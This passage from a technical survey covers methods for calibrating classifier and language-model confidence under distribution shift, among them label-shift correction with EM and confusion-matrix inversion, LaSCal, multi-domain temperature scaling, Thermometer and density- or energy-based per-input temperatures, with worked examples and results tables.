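The expectation consistency loss of Dong and colleagues changes the network instead of choosing a temperature afterwards. In its top-label version, an extra output layer learns from source labels to estimate the probability that the network's prediction is correct. Training then reduces the gap between the average estimates for source and target inputs that have the same confidence.

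This can help when the source contains the same kind of difficult inputs that are common in the target. If the network often misreads blurred digits in the source, the extra layer can learn to give blurred digits low estimates. When the target contains many more blurred digits, the loss pushes the network to be less confident on them than on sharp ones.

How well this works depends on the extra layer. Let η(x) be the true probability that the prediction for x is correct, and η̂(x) the layer's estimate. Among target inputs with confidence s, the accuracy is

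E_q[η(X) | s] = E_q[η̂(X) | s] + E_q[η(X) − η̂(X) | s].

If the loss is zero, the first term on the right equals the source average E_p[η̂(X) | s]. If the network is calibrated on the source and the layer's estimates are correct there on average, that source average is s. Hence

accuracy at confidence s − s = E_q[η(X) − η̂(X) | s].

The remaining calibration gap equals the layer's average error on target inputs. If the network and the layer both give predictions on sketches a 95% chance of being correct, but only 60% are correct, the loss can be zero while the gap is 35 points.

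Dong and colleagues' digit experiments use one dataset as the target and the other two together as the source. This table gives the average top-label ECEs, in percent, over ten runs. The robust method is the distributionally robust method from Wang, Liu and colleagues.

| Target and network | No correction | Source-fitted temperature | TransCal | Robust method | PseudoCal | Expectation consistency | Trained with target labels |
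|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 27.3 | 27.7 | 26.9 | 22.3 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 0.3 |
| MNIST, DenseNet40 | 23.4 | 21.6 | 19.8 | 14.8 | 9.7 | 9.2 | 1.4 |
| USPS, LeNet-5 | 22.9 | 22.7 | 21.8 | 15.5 | 8.9 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| USPS, ResNet20 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| USPS, DenseNet40 | 15.7 | 13.1 | 12.1 | 7.9 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 23.7 | 52.4 | 21.5 | 1.0 |
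| SVHN, ResNet20 | 68.2 | 68.1 | 59.4 | 40.1 | 48.2 | 36.8 | 0.5 |
| SVHN, DenseNet40 | 80.8 | 77.2 | 72.9 | 42.0 | 64.7 | 38.4 | 0.9 |

For the last column, which Dong and colleagues call the oracle, they trained the network with target labels and a smooth version of ECE. The network is much more flexible than a single number, so this is not an oracle temperature.

The new loss had both its largest improvements and its largest remaining errors on SVHN. For LeNet-5, it cut the ECE from 61.9% to 21.5%, but training with target labels gave about 1%. It beat the robust method by only 2.2 points, and the standard deviations across runs were 1.5 and 1.9 points. PseudoCal did much worse on SVHN, probably because the networks had learned too little about that dataset. An ECE of 80.8% means accuracy was below 20% if the network was overconfident throughout. On the other two targets, PseudoCal and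 the new loss were within a point of each other.

The pattern was similar on larger images. When the target was sketches of the ImageNet classes, the loss cut the ECE of three networks from 56–69% to 12–15%. PseudoCal achieved 13–17%, and training with target labels gave under 2%. On 12 tests with photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, the loss had the lowest average ECE of all the methods without target labels, but always by less than a percentage point.

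### Calibrating a language model against its earlier version

With language models, the extra information can come from a second model. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then use post-training to make it follow instructions and give answers people prefer. On multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities for the answer letters are often well calibrated after the first stage. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) concluded that post-training worsens this calibration, usually by making models overconfident.

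*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the pre-trained model to recalibrate the post-trained one. The simplest version runs both models on unlabelled questions and picks the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the pre-trained model's. This makes the post-trained model underconfident.

The problem comes from questions on which the two models choose different answers, because the pre-trained model's confidence applies to its own answer rather than the post-trained model's. Suppose the models disagree on 20% of questions, and on those the pre-trained model is 40% confident and right 40% of the time, while the post-trained model is right 55% of the time. If the post-trained model copied that 40% confidence, it would be 15 points underconfident on these questions, which would add 3 points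 to its overall calibration error.

Fitting a single temperature makes this worse. Take a question with two options, where the post-trained model prefers A and the pre-trained model gives A a probability of 0.3. Every finite temperature leaves the post-trained model's probability for A above 0.5, so the closest match comes as T goes to infinity. The same temperature applies to all questions, so a few disagreements also lower the confidence on questions where the models agree. (Luo and colleagues extend this result to k options when the pre-trained model gives the chosen answer less than 1/k, but the best temperature can then be finite if the pre-trained model prefers an option that the post-trained model ranks a close second.)

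Their method, disagreement-aware confidence alignment, fits the temperature only on questions where both models give the same answer. On 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, it reduced the average ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, a Google model, from 23.7% to 8.6%. Temperature scaling with labels gave 9.8%, perhaps because it fitted a separate temperature for each subject using few labelled questions. The two models can have different architectures. Using the pre-trained Gemma-3-12B as the reference reduced the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o on medical questions from 21.2% to 7.0%.

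The method assumes that the pre-trained model is calibrated on the target questions where the two models agree, but good calibration on familiar benchmarks does not guarantee this for a new task. It also assumes that a temperature fitted on those questions suits the others. Questions on which the models disagree are probably harder, and easy and hard inputs can need very different temperatures, as with the clear and foggy images. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares the intermediate layers of Llama-3.1-8B before and after post-training and objects that matching only the final confidence overlooks how those layers change.

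## Correcting probabilities when class proportions change

If only the class proportions have changed (label shift), Bayes' rule gives an exact correction from source to target probabilities once the new proportions are known. Without target labels, one can't count these proportions directly, but one can estimate them from the target inputs.

### Deriving the correction

Under label shift, p(x | y) = q(x | y). Applying Bayes' rule in each domain gives

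q(y | x) = p(x | y) q(y) / q(x) and p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y).

Substituting the second equation into the first,

q(y | x) = p(y | x) · [q(y) / p(y)] · [p(x) / q(x)].

The last factor is the same for every class, so it disappears when we rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. If wₖ is the target proportion of class k divided by its source proportion, then

q(Y = k | x) = wₖ p(Y = k | x) / Σⱼ wⱼ p(Y = j | x).

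Suppose a classifier gives a patient a 0.8 chance of disease, and prevalence falls from 50% in the source to 10% in the target. The ratios of target to source proportions are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for disease and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for no disease. Multiplying each predicted probability by its ratio gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a corrected chance of disease of 0.16/0.52 ≈ 0.31, which is now below one half.

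Temperature scaling could not have made this correction. Multiplying a probability by wₖ adds ln wₖ to its logit, whereas a temperature only rescales the logits. Both scores in this example must fall, with 0.2 dropping to about 0.03, but a temperature in a two-class problem moves both towards 0.5 or both away from it.

A real classifier's scores are not the true probabilities, but the derivation also works with the whole vector f(X) in place of x, because the distribution of f(X) within each class stays the same too. If the scores are canonically calibrated on the source, the corrected scores are therefore canonically calibrated on the target. Weaker forms of calibration are not enough. The earlier three-class example had perfect top-label and class-wise calibration, but the first class never occurred with one of the six vectors, (0.1, 0.6, 0.3). If that class grows from a third of the data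 to 60% and the others shrink equally, the correction raises its predicted probability for this vector from 0.1 to 0.25, although the class still never occurs with it.

### Estimating the new proportions

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed a method in 2002 based on expectation maximization (EM), which alternates between two estimates until they agree:

1. Start with the source proportions.
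2. Use the current proportions to correct the probabilities of every target input.
3. Average the corrected probabilities to get new proportions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the proportions stop changing.

In the earlier X-ray example, 10% of source patients have the disease, and the share of X-rays with a shadow rises from 24% to 36%. The estimated prevalence rises from 10% to 12%, 15% and 18% in the first three rounds and eventually settles at 40%. The corrected chance of disease is then 67% with a shadow and 25% without one, which are the correct values under label shift.

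Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, prove that EM cannot get stuck at a poor solution. It maximizes the likelihood of the target inputs, which, apart from a constant, is

Σᵢ log Σₖ [p(Y = k | xᵢ) / p(Y = k)] q(Y = k).

Each term is the log of a linear function of the unknown proportions, so the sum is concave and every local maximum is a global maximum.

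EM assumes that the source probabilities are calibrated, and temperature scaling leaves a kind of error that matters here. It can make a model's average probability for a class differ from how often the class occurs. If a model gives a disease an average probability of 12% when its source prevalence is 10%, EM will find an increase even in new source data. Alexandari and colleagues therefore add an offset for each class:

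fₖ ∝ exp(zₖ / T + bₖ).

Minimizing the NLL on labelled source examples fits the temperature T and the class offsets bₖ together. The derivative of the NLL with respect to bₖ is the average predicted probability of class k minus that class's share of the examples, so the two are equal for every class at the minimum. EM with this kind of calibration estimated label shift better than confusion-matrix methods did on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and scans for diabetic eye disease.

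Those methods have a different advantage, which is that they don't need calibrated probabilities. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use only the predicted classes. Let C be the matrix whose entry Cᵢⱼ is the share of source examples that the model assigns to class i and that belong to class j. If μ holds the shares of target inputs assigned to each class, then under label shift

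μ = Cw, so w = C⁻¹μ.

With two classes, this amounts to one line of algebra. If a shadow counts as a prediction of disease, the model flags 60% of patients with the disease and 20% of the others. A prevalence of π then gives

0.36 = 0.6π + 0.2(1 − π),

so π = 0.4, the same answer as EM. (After submitting their paper, Lipton and colleagues learned that epidemiologists had used such an estimator in 1966.)

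The inversion also magnifies sampling noise. Here it divides by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so an error of 1 percentage point in the share of shadows becomes an error of 2.5 points in the estimated prevalence. If the model flagged 25% of patients with the disease instead of 60%, the divisor would be 0.05 and the same error would become 20 points. Noise can also make a ratio negative, in which case Lipton and colleagues set it to zero. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a later variant, RLLS, that penalizes ratios far from 1.

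### Updating the proportions one input at a time

Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, replace EM's repeated averaging with a running count. Their method, LEIP, first takes the target inputs on which the model is most confident and counts their predicted classes. The model's lowest recall (the share of a class it identifies correctly) for any class on source validation data determines the size of this first group. LEIP then goes through the remaining inputs from most to least confident, corrects each prediction using the current proportions, and adds the new predicted class to the count. A final pass corrects the predictions for all the inputs using the resulting proportions and counts the classes again.

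The table shows the mean squared error (×1,000) of the estimated ratios on CIFAR-10 after a severe artificial label shift. Each method had 2,500 labelled source images for validation.

| Source calibration | RLLS | EM | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.27 | 14.06 | 12.62 |
| Temperature only | 5.03 | 9.53 | 7.57 |
| Temperature and class offsets | 4.66 | 3.16 | 2.07 |
| A scale and an offset for each class | 4.07 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

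Adding class offsets to the calibration made a larger difference than the choice between EM and LEIP. LEIP was the most accurate method with these offsets, but with temperature scaling alone, it did worse than EM in all nine settings on handwritten digits.

LEIP needs an accurate classifier because it counts predicted classes instead of adding up probabilities. In the X-ray example, the chance of disease never exceeds 25% on the source, so the model predicts "healthy" for everyone and LEIP would estimate a prevalence of zero.

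Zhang and colleagues measured errors in the ratios but did not measure calibration after the correction. They found that under severe shift the correction raised accuracy slightly but lowered average recall across classes, and they conclude that such corrections do not consistently improve classifiers. However, correct probabilities would often lower recall on classes that have become rare, so this finding is weak evidence about calibration.

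### LaSCal

Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2024), in *LaSCal*, use the ratios to estimate the calibration error itself without target labels. Let B be a bin of scores for class k. By Bayes' rule and the label shift assumption,

q(Y = k | score in B) = wₖ · p(Y = k, score in B) / q(score in B).

The first factor comes from a method such as RLLS. The second is the share of all source examples that belong to class k and have a score in the bin. The denominator is the share of target inputs in the bin, which can be computed without labels.

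In the example where prevalence falls from 50% to 10%, suppose 10% of source patients have a score near 0.8, and 80% of those have the disease. Patients with both the disease and a score near 0.8 then make up 8% of all source patients. Under label shift, 5.2% of target patients would have a score near 0.8, and the estimated frequency of disease among them is 0.2 × 0.08 / 0.052 ≈ 0.31, so the score is too high by about 0.49.

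LaSCal then calibrates the model as follows:

1. Estimate the ratio for each class.
2. Apply a trial temperature to the source and target logits.
3. Estimate the true frequency in each bin for every class.
4. Average the squared gap between these frequencies and the scores over target inputs and classes.
5. Repeat for other temperatures and keep the one with the smallest average.

The main tests used a source with unequal class proportions and a balanced target. In the CIFAR sources, the most common class had ten times as many images as the rarest. The other two datasets were Amazon reviews, rated one to five stars, and iWildCam, camera-trap photographs of 20 animal species. The results are class-wise calibration errors, averaged over four networks. The errors are squared, summed over classes and multiplied by 100, so they can't be compared with the ECEs in earlier tables.

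| Dataset | No correction | Source-fitted temperature | TransCal | EM with class offsets | LaSCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.62 | 4.88 | 6.53 | 4.39 | 4.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.47 | 28.54 | 56.37 | 26.43 | 5.87 |
| Amazon | 19.19 | 6.10 | 10.25 | 3.05 | 3.38 |
| iWildCam | 19.36 | 17.33 | 14.67 | 19.31 | 14.71 |

LaSCal beat source-fitted temperature scaling on all four datasets, but EM did slightly better than LaSCal on two. Popordanoska and colleagues describe the EM baseline both as label shift adaptation and as calibration on the source, so it may omit the final multiplication by the ratios.

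The large gain on CIFAR-100 should be interpreted cautiously. A model that always predicts the class base rates has no calibration error. On a balanced target with 100 classes, every base rate is 0.01, and a very high temperature brings any model's probabilities close to that value. Popordanoska and colleagues report that LaSCal's temperature on CIFAR-100 was considerably higher than those of related methods, and suspect that the optimization process is the cause. However, minimizing calibration error alone would favour such a temperature even if the optimization worked perfectly. Temperature doesn't affect accuracy, so measuring accuracy would not reveal the problem.

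Top-label calibration is a better check because near-uniform probabilities would make the model badly underconfident. On Amazon reviews, LaSCal reduced one network's top-label ECE from 19.1% to 2.8%, while the source-fitted temperature and EM each reached 3.5%. A version of LaSCal that minimizes top-label calibration error had the lowest average top-label calibration error on Amazon and iWildCam. These tests did not include CIFAR-100.

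The error estimate is useful even without fitting a temperature to it. In a test on tissue images with or without a tumour, the source data had five negatives for every positive, and the target data ranged from the same mix to four positives for every negative. The estimates stayed close to the errors measured with labels, though they varied more as the shift grew. With 1,000 images they were too high, and Popordanoska and colleagues suggest that about 4,000 are needed.

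LaSCal never changes the predicted class, which is safer when the ratios are wrong but rules out the full correction. In the example, it can estimate that a score of 0.8 should be 0.31, but no temperature can lower the score below 0.5. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) proposes DMcal, a two-class method that uses the estimated frequencies as the new probabilities. It makes one histogram of source scores for each class, finds the mixture of the two that best matches the target scores, and replaces each score with the share of positives in its bin. It then smooths the results and ensures they never decrease as the score rises.

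### When the premises fail

All these methods require the distribution of inputs within each class to stay the same. Suppose prevalence at the target hospital is still 10%, but a new scanner shows a shadow in a third of healthy patients instead of a fifth. The share of X-rays with a shadow again rises to 36%, so both EM and matrix inversion estimate a prevalence of 40%. The correction then gives patients with a shadow a 67% chance of disease, which is much further from the true 17% than the uncorrected 25%.

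Moderate violations may do less damage. Popordanoska and colleagues also tested LaSCal on reviews by new users (Amazon) and images from camera traps in new places (iWildCam), while changing the class proportions. On Amazon, LaSCal's average error was 3.2, compared with 6.6 for a temperature fitted on source data. On iWildCam, the averages were 14.4 and 17.5. Isotonic regression fitted on source labels had a lower average error there, 6.9, but its error ranged from 3.8 to 14.5 depending on the network.

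Every class in the target must also occur in the source. If a new disease causes shadows, its ratio has a zero in the denominator and the classifier has no output for it, so the methods assign its cases to the known classes. Very rare source classes cause a milder form of this problem. On one CIFAR-100 network with a calibration error of 65.7, LaSCal's estimate of that error was 64.0 with ratios from RLLS but over 134,000 with ratios from plain matrix inversion.

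Finally, the confusion matrix must be invertible. If a model makes the same predictions for viral and bacterial pneumonia, any split between the two fits the target data equally well. Lipton and colleagues suggest merging such classes, which gives their combined proportion but not the split. If the matrix isn't invertible only because the model never predicts a rare class, using the model's probabilities instead of its predicted classes can make it invertible. EM has the same limitation. Every local maximum of its likelihood is also a global maximum, but many different proportions can reach that maximum.

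### Applying the correction to a covariate shift

In the covariate shift version of the X-ray example, the source probabilities of 25% and 5% are still correct, and the true prevalence is 12%, which is their average over the target cases. EM computes this average in its first round, and Moreo notes that averaging calibrated probabilities gives an accurate prevalence estimate under covariate shift. But EM continues until its estimate reaches 40%, changing the correct probabilities to 67% and 25% and creating an average calibration error of 28 points. Under label shift, leaving the probabilities uncorrected would cause an error of the same size.

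Unlabelled data can sometimes reveal the mistake. If the only information is whether an X-ray has a shadow, label shift can explain any share of shadows between 20% and 60%, so only a share outside that range would rule it out. More detailed inputs make a stricter test possible:

| X-ray | Healthy patients | Patients with the disease | Label shift to 40% prevalence | Another possible target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
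| No shadow | 80% | 40% | 64% | 64% |
| Faint shadow | 15% | 20% | 17% | 30% |
| Clear shadow | 5% | 40% | 19% | 6% |

The two targets have the same total share of shadows, but no mixture of the two kinds of patient can produce 30% faint shadows. The last column therefore rules out pure label shift.

Lipton and colleagues propose a general version of this test, which weights each source example by the estimated ratio for its class and then compares the average features of the weighted source with those of the target. Under label shift, the averages should differ by no more than sampling error. The comparison must use more than the predicted classes, because the ratios found by matrix inversion already make those match.

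Passing this test does not confirm label shift, because a covariate shift could also produce predicted class frequencies of exactly 64%, 17% and 19%. A change in these frequencies shows only that the inputs have changed.

The choice between assuming label shift and assuming covariate shift therefore has to depend partly on how the data arise. Label shift is more plausible when the class causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift is more plausible when the input causes the class. Researchers can disagree about which applies even when the shift was created for an experiment. Chen and Su presented HeadToTail, their 2023 calibration method, as addressing covariate shift, but Moreo argues that their setting is closer to label shift because only the class proportions change.

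## Setting the temperature by domain or by input

A hospital that wants reliable probabilities from its first day at a new site has no scans from that site to learn from, so it has to prepare with the data it already has. It can fit temperatures on several labelled domains or on deliberately corrupted images, which works if the new shift resembles the ones it prepared for. It can also raise the temperature for unusual inputs, which works if the classifier is wrong more often on those inputs, and by a predictable amount.

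### Pooling and clustering domains

Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, train a classifier on some domains, calibrate it on others, and test it on a domain from neither group. They compare three algorithms:

- **Pooled:** fit one temperature on all the calibration domains together.
- **Nearest cluster:** group the calibration images into clusters by their features in a late layer of the network, and fit a temperature for each cluster. A new image gets the temperature of the cluster whose centre is closest.
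- **Regression:** fit the same cluster temperatures, then a linear function that predicts a cluster's temperature from its average features. Apply that function to each new image.

Their argument for using more domains comes from importance weighting. If w(x) is the target density divided by the density of the calibration data, the average loss on the calibration data differs from the average loss on the target by at most

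√(Var(w) · E[ℓ²]),

where ℓ is the loss on one calibration example. In the earlier example with fog in half the target images and 10% of the source images, the weights of 0.56 and 5 have a variance of 1.78. If a second calibration domain raises the foggy share from 10% to 30%, the weights become 0.71 and 1.67, and the variance falls to 0.19. Nobody has to estimate the weights to get this benefit. The bound still assumes covariate shift, and it is useless if the target contains a kind of image that no calibration domain has.

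On Office-Home, each test used one domain for training, two for calibration and one as the target. DomainNet has six domains, so each test used two, three and one. These are average ECEs in percent:

| Correction | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 17.0 |
| Temperature from the training domains | 10.5 | 16.9 |
| Pooled | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Nearest cluster | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Regression | 6.9 | 9.3 |
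| Oracle temperature | 3.9 | 2.0 |

Using extra domains clearly helped, but the more elaborate algorithms did not reliably beat pooling. The regression learns a function of hundreds of features from only eight or nine clusters, which may be why it did worst of the three on DomainNet. Gong and colleagues also report lower errors than TransCal and the weighting method of Pampari and Ermon. However, this comparison is weak because they copied the figures for those two methods from the original papers, which used different networks.

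On three of the 12 Office-Home splits, all three algorithms did worse than no correction. When the network was trained on product pictures and the target was photographs, pooling raised the ECE from 4.6% to 10.8%. In all three cases, the network was already within one percentage point of the oracle's ECE, and the calibration domains included clip art, which is harder, so the temperature was probably too high for the easier target. Gong and colleagues also found that errors were lowest for targets in the middle of the range from crude drawings to photographs, where there are similar domains on both sides.

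### Predicting a temperature from features

A single temperature can give a low calibration error on pooled data but a much higher one within individual domains. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) show this in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* using ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. They treat each combination of corruption and strength as a domain. With one temperature for a ResNet-50 network, the ECE was 1.1% on the pooled images but averaged 5.8% within the domains. Pooling hid the error because underconfidence on easy domains cancelled overconfidence on hard ones.

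Their method, multi-domain temperature scaling, has three steps:

1. Fit a separate temperature T_d on the labelled data of each domain d.
2. Take the late-layer features φ(x) of every calibration input and use linear regression to predict the temperature of its domain. This means choosing the coefficients θ that minimize Σ (θ · φ(x) − T_d)² over all inputs.
3. Give each new input the temperature θ · φ(x).

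The user does not need to know which domain a new input comes from. But every input in a domain has the same T_d during the regression, so the method learns to recognize difficult domains, not difficult inputs within a domain.

The table shows average ECEs in percent within new domains, all for ResNet-50:

| Calibration domains | New domains | No correction | Pooled temperature | Predicted temperature |
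|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean and corrupted at strengths 1 and 5 | Strengths 2 to 4 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Microscope images of cells, 4 experiments | 14 other experiments | 26.2 | 13.8 | 5.3 |
| Landmark photographs, 30 collections | 14 other collections | 11.4 | 10.8 | 9.8 |

The cell images are the most convincing case because the differences between experiments are real and the gain is large. The landmark results are harder to interpret because some collections may have only about 300 images. With that few images and 20 bins, noise alone could give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of several percent.

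In the ImageNet test, the new corruptions were weaker than the strongest ones used for calibration. Yu and colleagues also ran a harder version, calibrating on strengths up to 4 and testing on strength 5:

| Network | No correction | Pooled temperature | Predicted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 11.5 | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| BiT-M-R50 | 9.1 | 11.0 | 7.7 |
| ViT-Base | 7.0 | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| EfficientNet-b1 | 6.4 | 10.5 | 8.3 |

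The predicted temperature beat the pooled one every time, but for EfficientNet-b1 it was worse than no correction. Yu and colleagues suggest that training on heavily altered images had made this network unusually robust to strong corruption. Alternatively, the network may have been underconfident on the milder images and received a temperature below 1, which made it overconfident on the harder ones.

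They also prove a bound on how far the learned correction can be from the best one for a new domain. The bound is the sum of the errors in the known domains, the distance from the new domain to the closest mixture of known ones, and a term that is small only if a single correction suits both the new domain and that mixture. Checking that last term requires target labels, as does checking Ben-David and colleagues' assumption that one classifier does well on source and target.

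### Thermometer and language-model tasks

Language models face new tasks all the time, and often nobody has labelled answers for them. Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, treat each task as a domain. They train a small network ψ that takes the language model's internal features φ(x) for a question and outputs a temperature. For a new task with N unlabelled questions, the temperature is the average

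T = (1/N) Σₙ ψ(φ(xₙ)).

Each training step picks a task, averages the outputs of ψ over a batch of its questions to get a temperature, and adjusts ψ to lower the NLL of the correct answers at that temperature. A penalty discourages extreme temperatures. Unlike Yu and colleagues' method, this one doesn't fit a separate temperature for each task, and ψ can be nonlinear. A linear version had an average ECE of 10.2% on MMLU, compared with 7.8% for the full method.

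To test it, they held out one task at a time and trained on the others. BIG-bench is a more varied benchmark than MMLU, from which they took 23 multiple-choice tasks. LLaMA-2-Chat 7B is a Meta model and FLAN-T5-XL a Google one. These are average ECEs in percent:

| Model and benchmark | No correction | One temperature from the other tasks | Thermometer | Temperature fitted with the task's labels |
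|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, MMLU | 26.0 | 11.9 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, BIG-bench | 23.3 | 8.7 | 9.0 | 4.4 |
| FLAN-T5-XL, MMLU | 18.1 | 9.3 | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| FLAN-T5-XL, BIG-bench | 19.2 | 12.1 | 7.8 | 4.3 |

Most of the gain came from using other tasks, and for LLaMA-2 on BIG-bench, predicting the temperature gave no further improvement. MMLU is a favourable test because all its subjects use the same four-option format, so a held-out subject closely resembles the rest. On MMLU, calibration error fell sharply as the number of training tasks rose from five to ten, then more slowly up to 56. Thermometer did better than fitting a temperature to labelled questions from the new task when there were fewer than about 30 of them.

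For questions with free-form answers, Shen and colleagues asked the model whether its own answer was correct and calibrated the probability of "yes". Their method reduced the average ECE on six new datasets from 12.7% to 6.5%, compared with 7.1% for a single temperature taken from the training datasets. They counted an answer as correct if it shared even one word with the reference answer, so these results are weak evidence of calibration under a stricter standard.

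*Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Calibration in Self-Improving Large Language Models* (2025) later adapted Thermometer's network to language models that improve themselves. Another later method, by Luo and colleagues, uses the pre-trained model as a reference and needs neither labelled tasks nor an extra network. They didn't compare it with methods that train such a network, so their results don't show which approach works better.

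*TTCL* (2026) goes further and trains the language model on the new task itself. It generates several responses to each unlabelled question and uses them to derive training signals for correctness and confidence. The paper reports an average ECE reduction of about 71% for base models on eight benchmarks, along with higher accuracy. Like other self-labelling methods, it misses consistent errors, because comparing responses does not reveal a mistake that the model makes in all of them.

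### Corrupting the calibration set

When only one labelled domain is available, researchers can create others by altering its images. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues add random noise of various strengths to the labelled source images and fit the usual correction on the result. The noise makes the classifier produce more errors, and because the labels are still known, fitting on those errors raises the temperature.

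In the two-class example with a constant margin of 4, suppose the calibration set is half clean images, on which the model is 95% accurate, and half noisy ones, on which it is 75% accurate. Overall accuracy is 85%, so the temperature is 4 / ln(0.85/0.15) = 2.31 and every prediction has a confidence of 0.85, which is too low for the clean images and too high for the noisy ones.

| Images | Accuracy | Gap with the clean-image temperature, 1.36 | Gap with the mixed temperature, 2.31 |
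|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95% | 0 | 10 points too low |
| Noisy | 75% | 20 points too high | 10 points too high |
| A worse shift | 60% | 35 points too high | 25 points too high |

The mixed temperature improves calibration under shift but makes the model underconfident on clean data. This matches the trade-off that Tomani, Gruber and colleagues found in real networks. Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, describe the resulting calibration on clean images as worse than with no correction.

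Salvador and colleagues avoid this compromise by keeping a separate temperature for each strength of pixelation. If the target is clean, its average confidence should lead the method to select the clean temperature. In the constant-margin example, however, confidence is the same at every accuracy, so it would not help in choosing a temperature.

Both approaches also work only if the artificial corruption changes the network's outputs in the same way as the real shift. Noise or pixelation may reproduce the effect of a worse camera, but there is little reason to expect them to reproduce the effect of a different patient population.

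### Raising the temperature with distance

Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, object that adding noise amounts to a strong assumption about the target. Their method, density-aware calibration (DAC), uses only ordinary source data and gives each input its own temperature:

T(x) = w₀ + Σₗ wₗ sₗ(x).

Here sₗ(x) is the distance, in layer l of the network, between the features of x and those of its k-th nearest training example, after scaling the features to the same length. The value of k ranges from 10 to 200 depending on the dataset. The weights wₗ cannot be negative, so a more distant input never gets a lower temperature. The method fits these weights on a source validation set by minimizing the squared error that the Brier score measures. One can then apply another correction, such as ordinary temperature scaling, to the rescaled logits.

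The fit can learn from source data because some source inputs are more unusual than others. Suppose there is one layer, the margin is always 4, and half the source inputs are typical and half unusual. The formula T = 0.8 + 1.7s then calibrates both halves, whereas a single temperature of 1.50 gives every input a confidence of about 0.94. The last three rows are possible targets:

| Inputs | Distance s | Accuracy | T | Confidence |
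|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, typical | 0.2 | 97% | 1.14 | 0.97 |
| Source, unusual | 0.6 | 90% | 1.82 | 0.90 |
| Foggy images | 1.0 | 75% | 2.50 | 0.83 |
| Sharp images from a new camera | 1.0 | 97% | 2.50 | 0.83 |
| Familiar-looking images, often misclassified | 0.2 | 60% | 1.14 | 0.97 |

On the foggy images, the distance-based temperature cuts the gap from 18.5 points to 8. The rest remains because accuracy fell faster with distance than it did on the source data.

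The new camera's images are far from the training data but easy to classify. The formula cannot distinguish them from foggy images, so the model is 14 points underconfident on them, compared with 3.5 points with the single temperature. On the familiar-looking images, it is 37 points overconfident, slightly worse than with the single temperature. Such overconfidence can occur near a class boundary, or when a clinic changes its diagnostic threshold and the scans look the same as before. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2024) points out that DAC ignores the neighbours' labels, so an input surrounded by examples of one class gets the same temperature as one surrounded by a mixture.

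Tomani, Waseda and colleagues tested DAC on clean and corrupted images, with 18 kinds of corruption. These are ECEs in percent, averaged over clean images and all five strengths:

| Dataset and network | No correction | Temperature scaling | With DAC added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 19.3 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 34.4 | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet121 | 23.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
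| ImageNet, DenseNet169 | 13.3 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| ImageNet, Xception | 30.5 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Adding DAC to five corrections on 12 networks lowered the average ECE in 59 of the 60 cases, though sometimes only by a few hundredths of a percentage point. In the remaining case, a flexible neural-network correction on CIFAR-100, average ECE rose from 11.0% to 15.0%. Calibration on clean images changed little, an advantage over fitting on noisy ones. The largest learned weights were on a few hidden layers and never on the logits, so the hidden layers seem to contain information about errors that ordinary post-hoc methods discard.

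Corruptions suit this method because they make images both more unusual and harder to classify. The tests therefore show that distance is useful when the premise holds, but they include few cases like the new camera.

### Energy and unrelated images

Kim and Kwon replace distance with a quantity that requires only the logits. The energy of an input is

F(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ).

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, but energy also depends on the size of the logits. Logits of (4, 0) and (10, 6) both give a confidence of 0.98, yet their negative energies are 4.02 and 10.02. Training tends to produce high negative energy on familiar inputs, so a low value suggests that an input is unfamiliar, even when confidence is high. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, average negative energy fell along with accuracy.

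Their method first fits an ordinary source temperature T₀. It then fits one normal curve to the energies of correct predictions and another to those of wrong ones. If P₁ and P₂ are the heights of these curves at an input's energy, its temperature is

T(x) = T₀ − θ₁P₁ + θ₂P₂.

The method lowers the temperature when an input's energy is typical of correct predictions and raises it when the energy is typical of errors. It fits θ₁ and θ₂ by minimizing the squared error of the probabilities on the calibration data.

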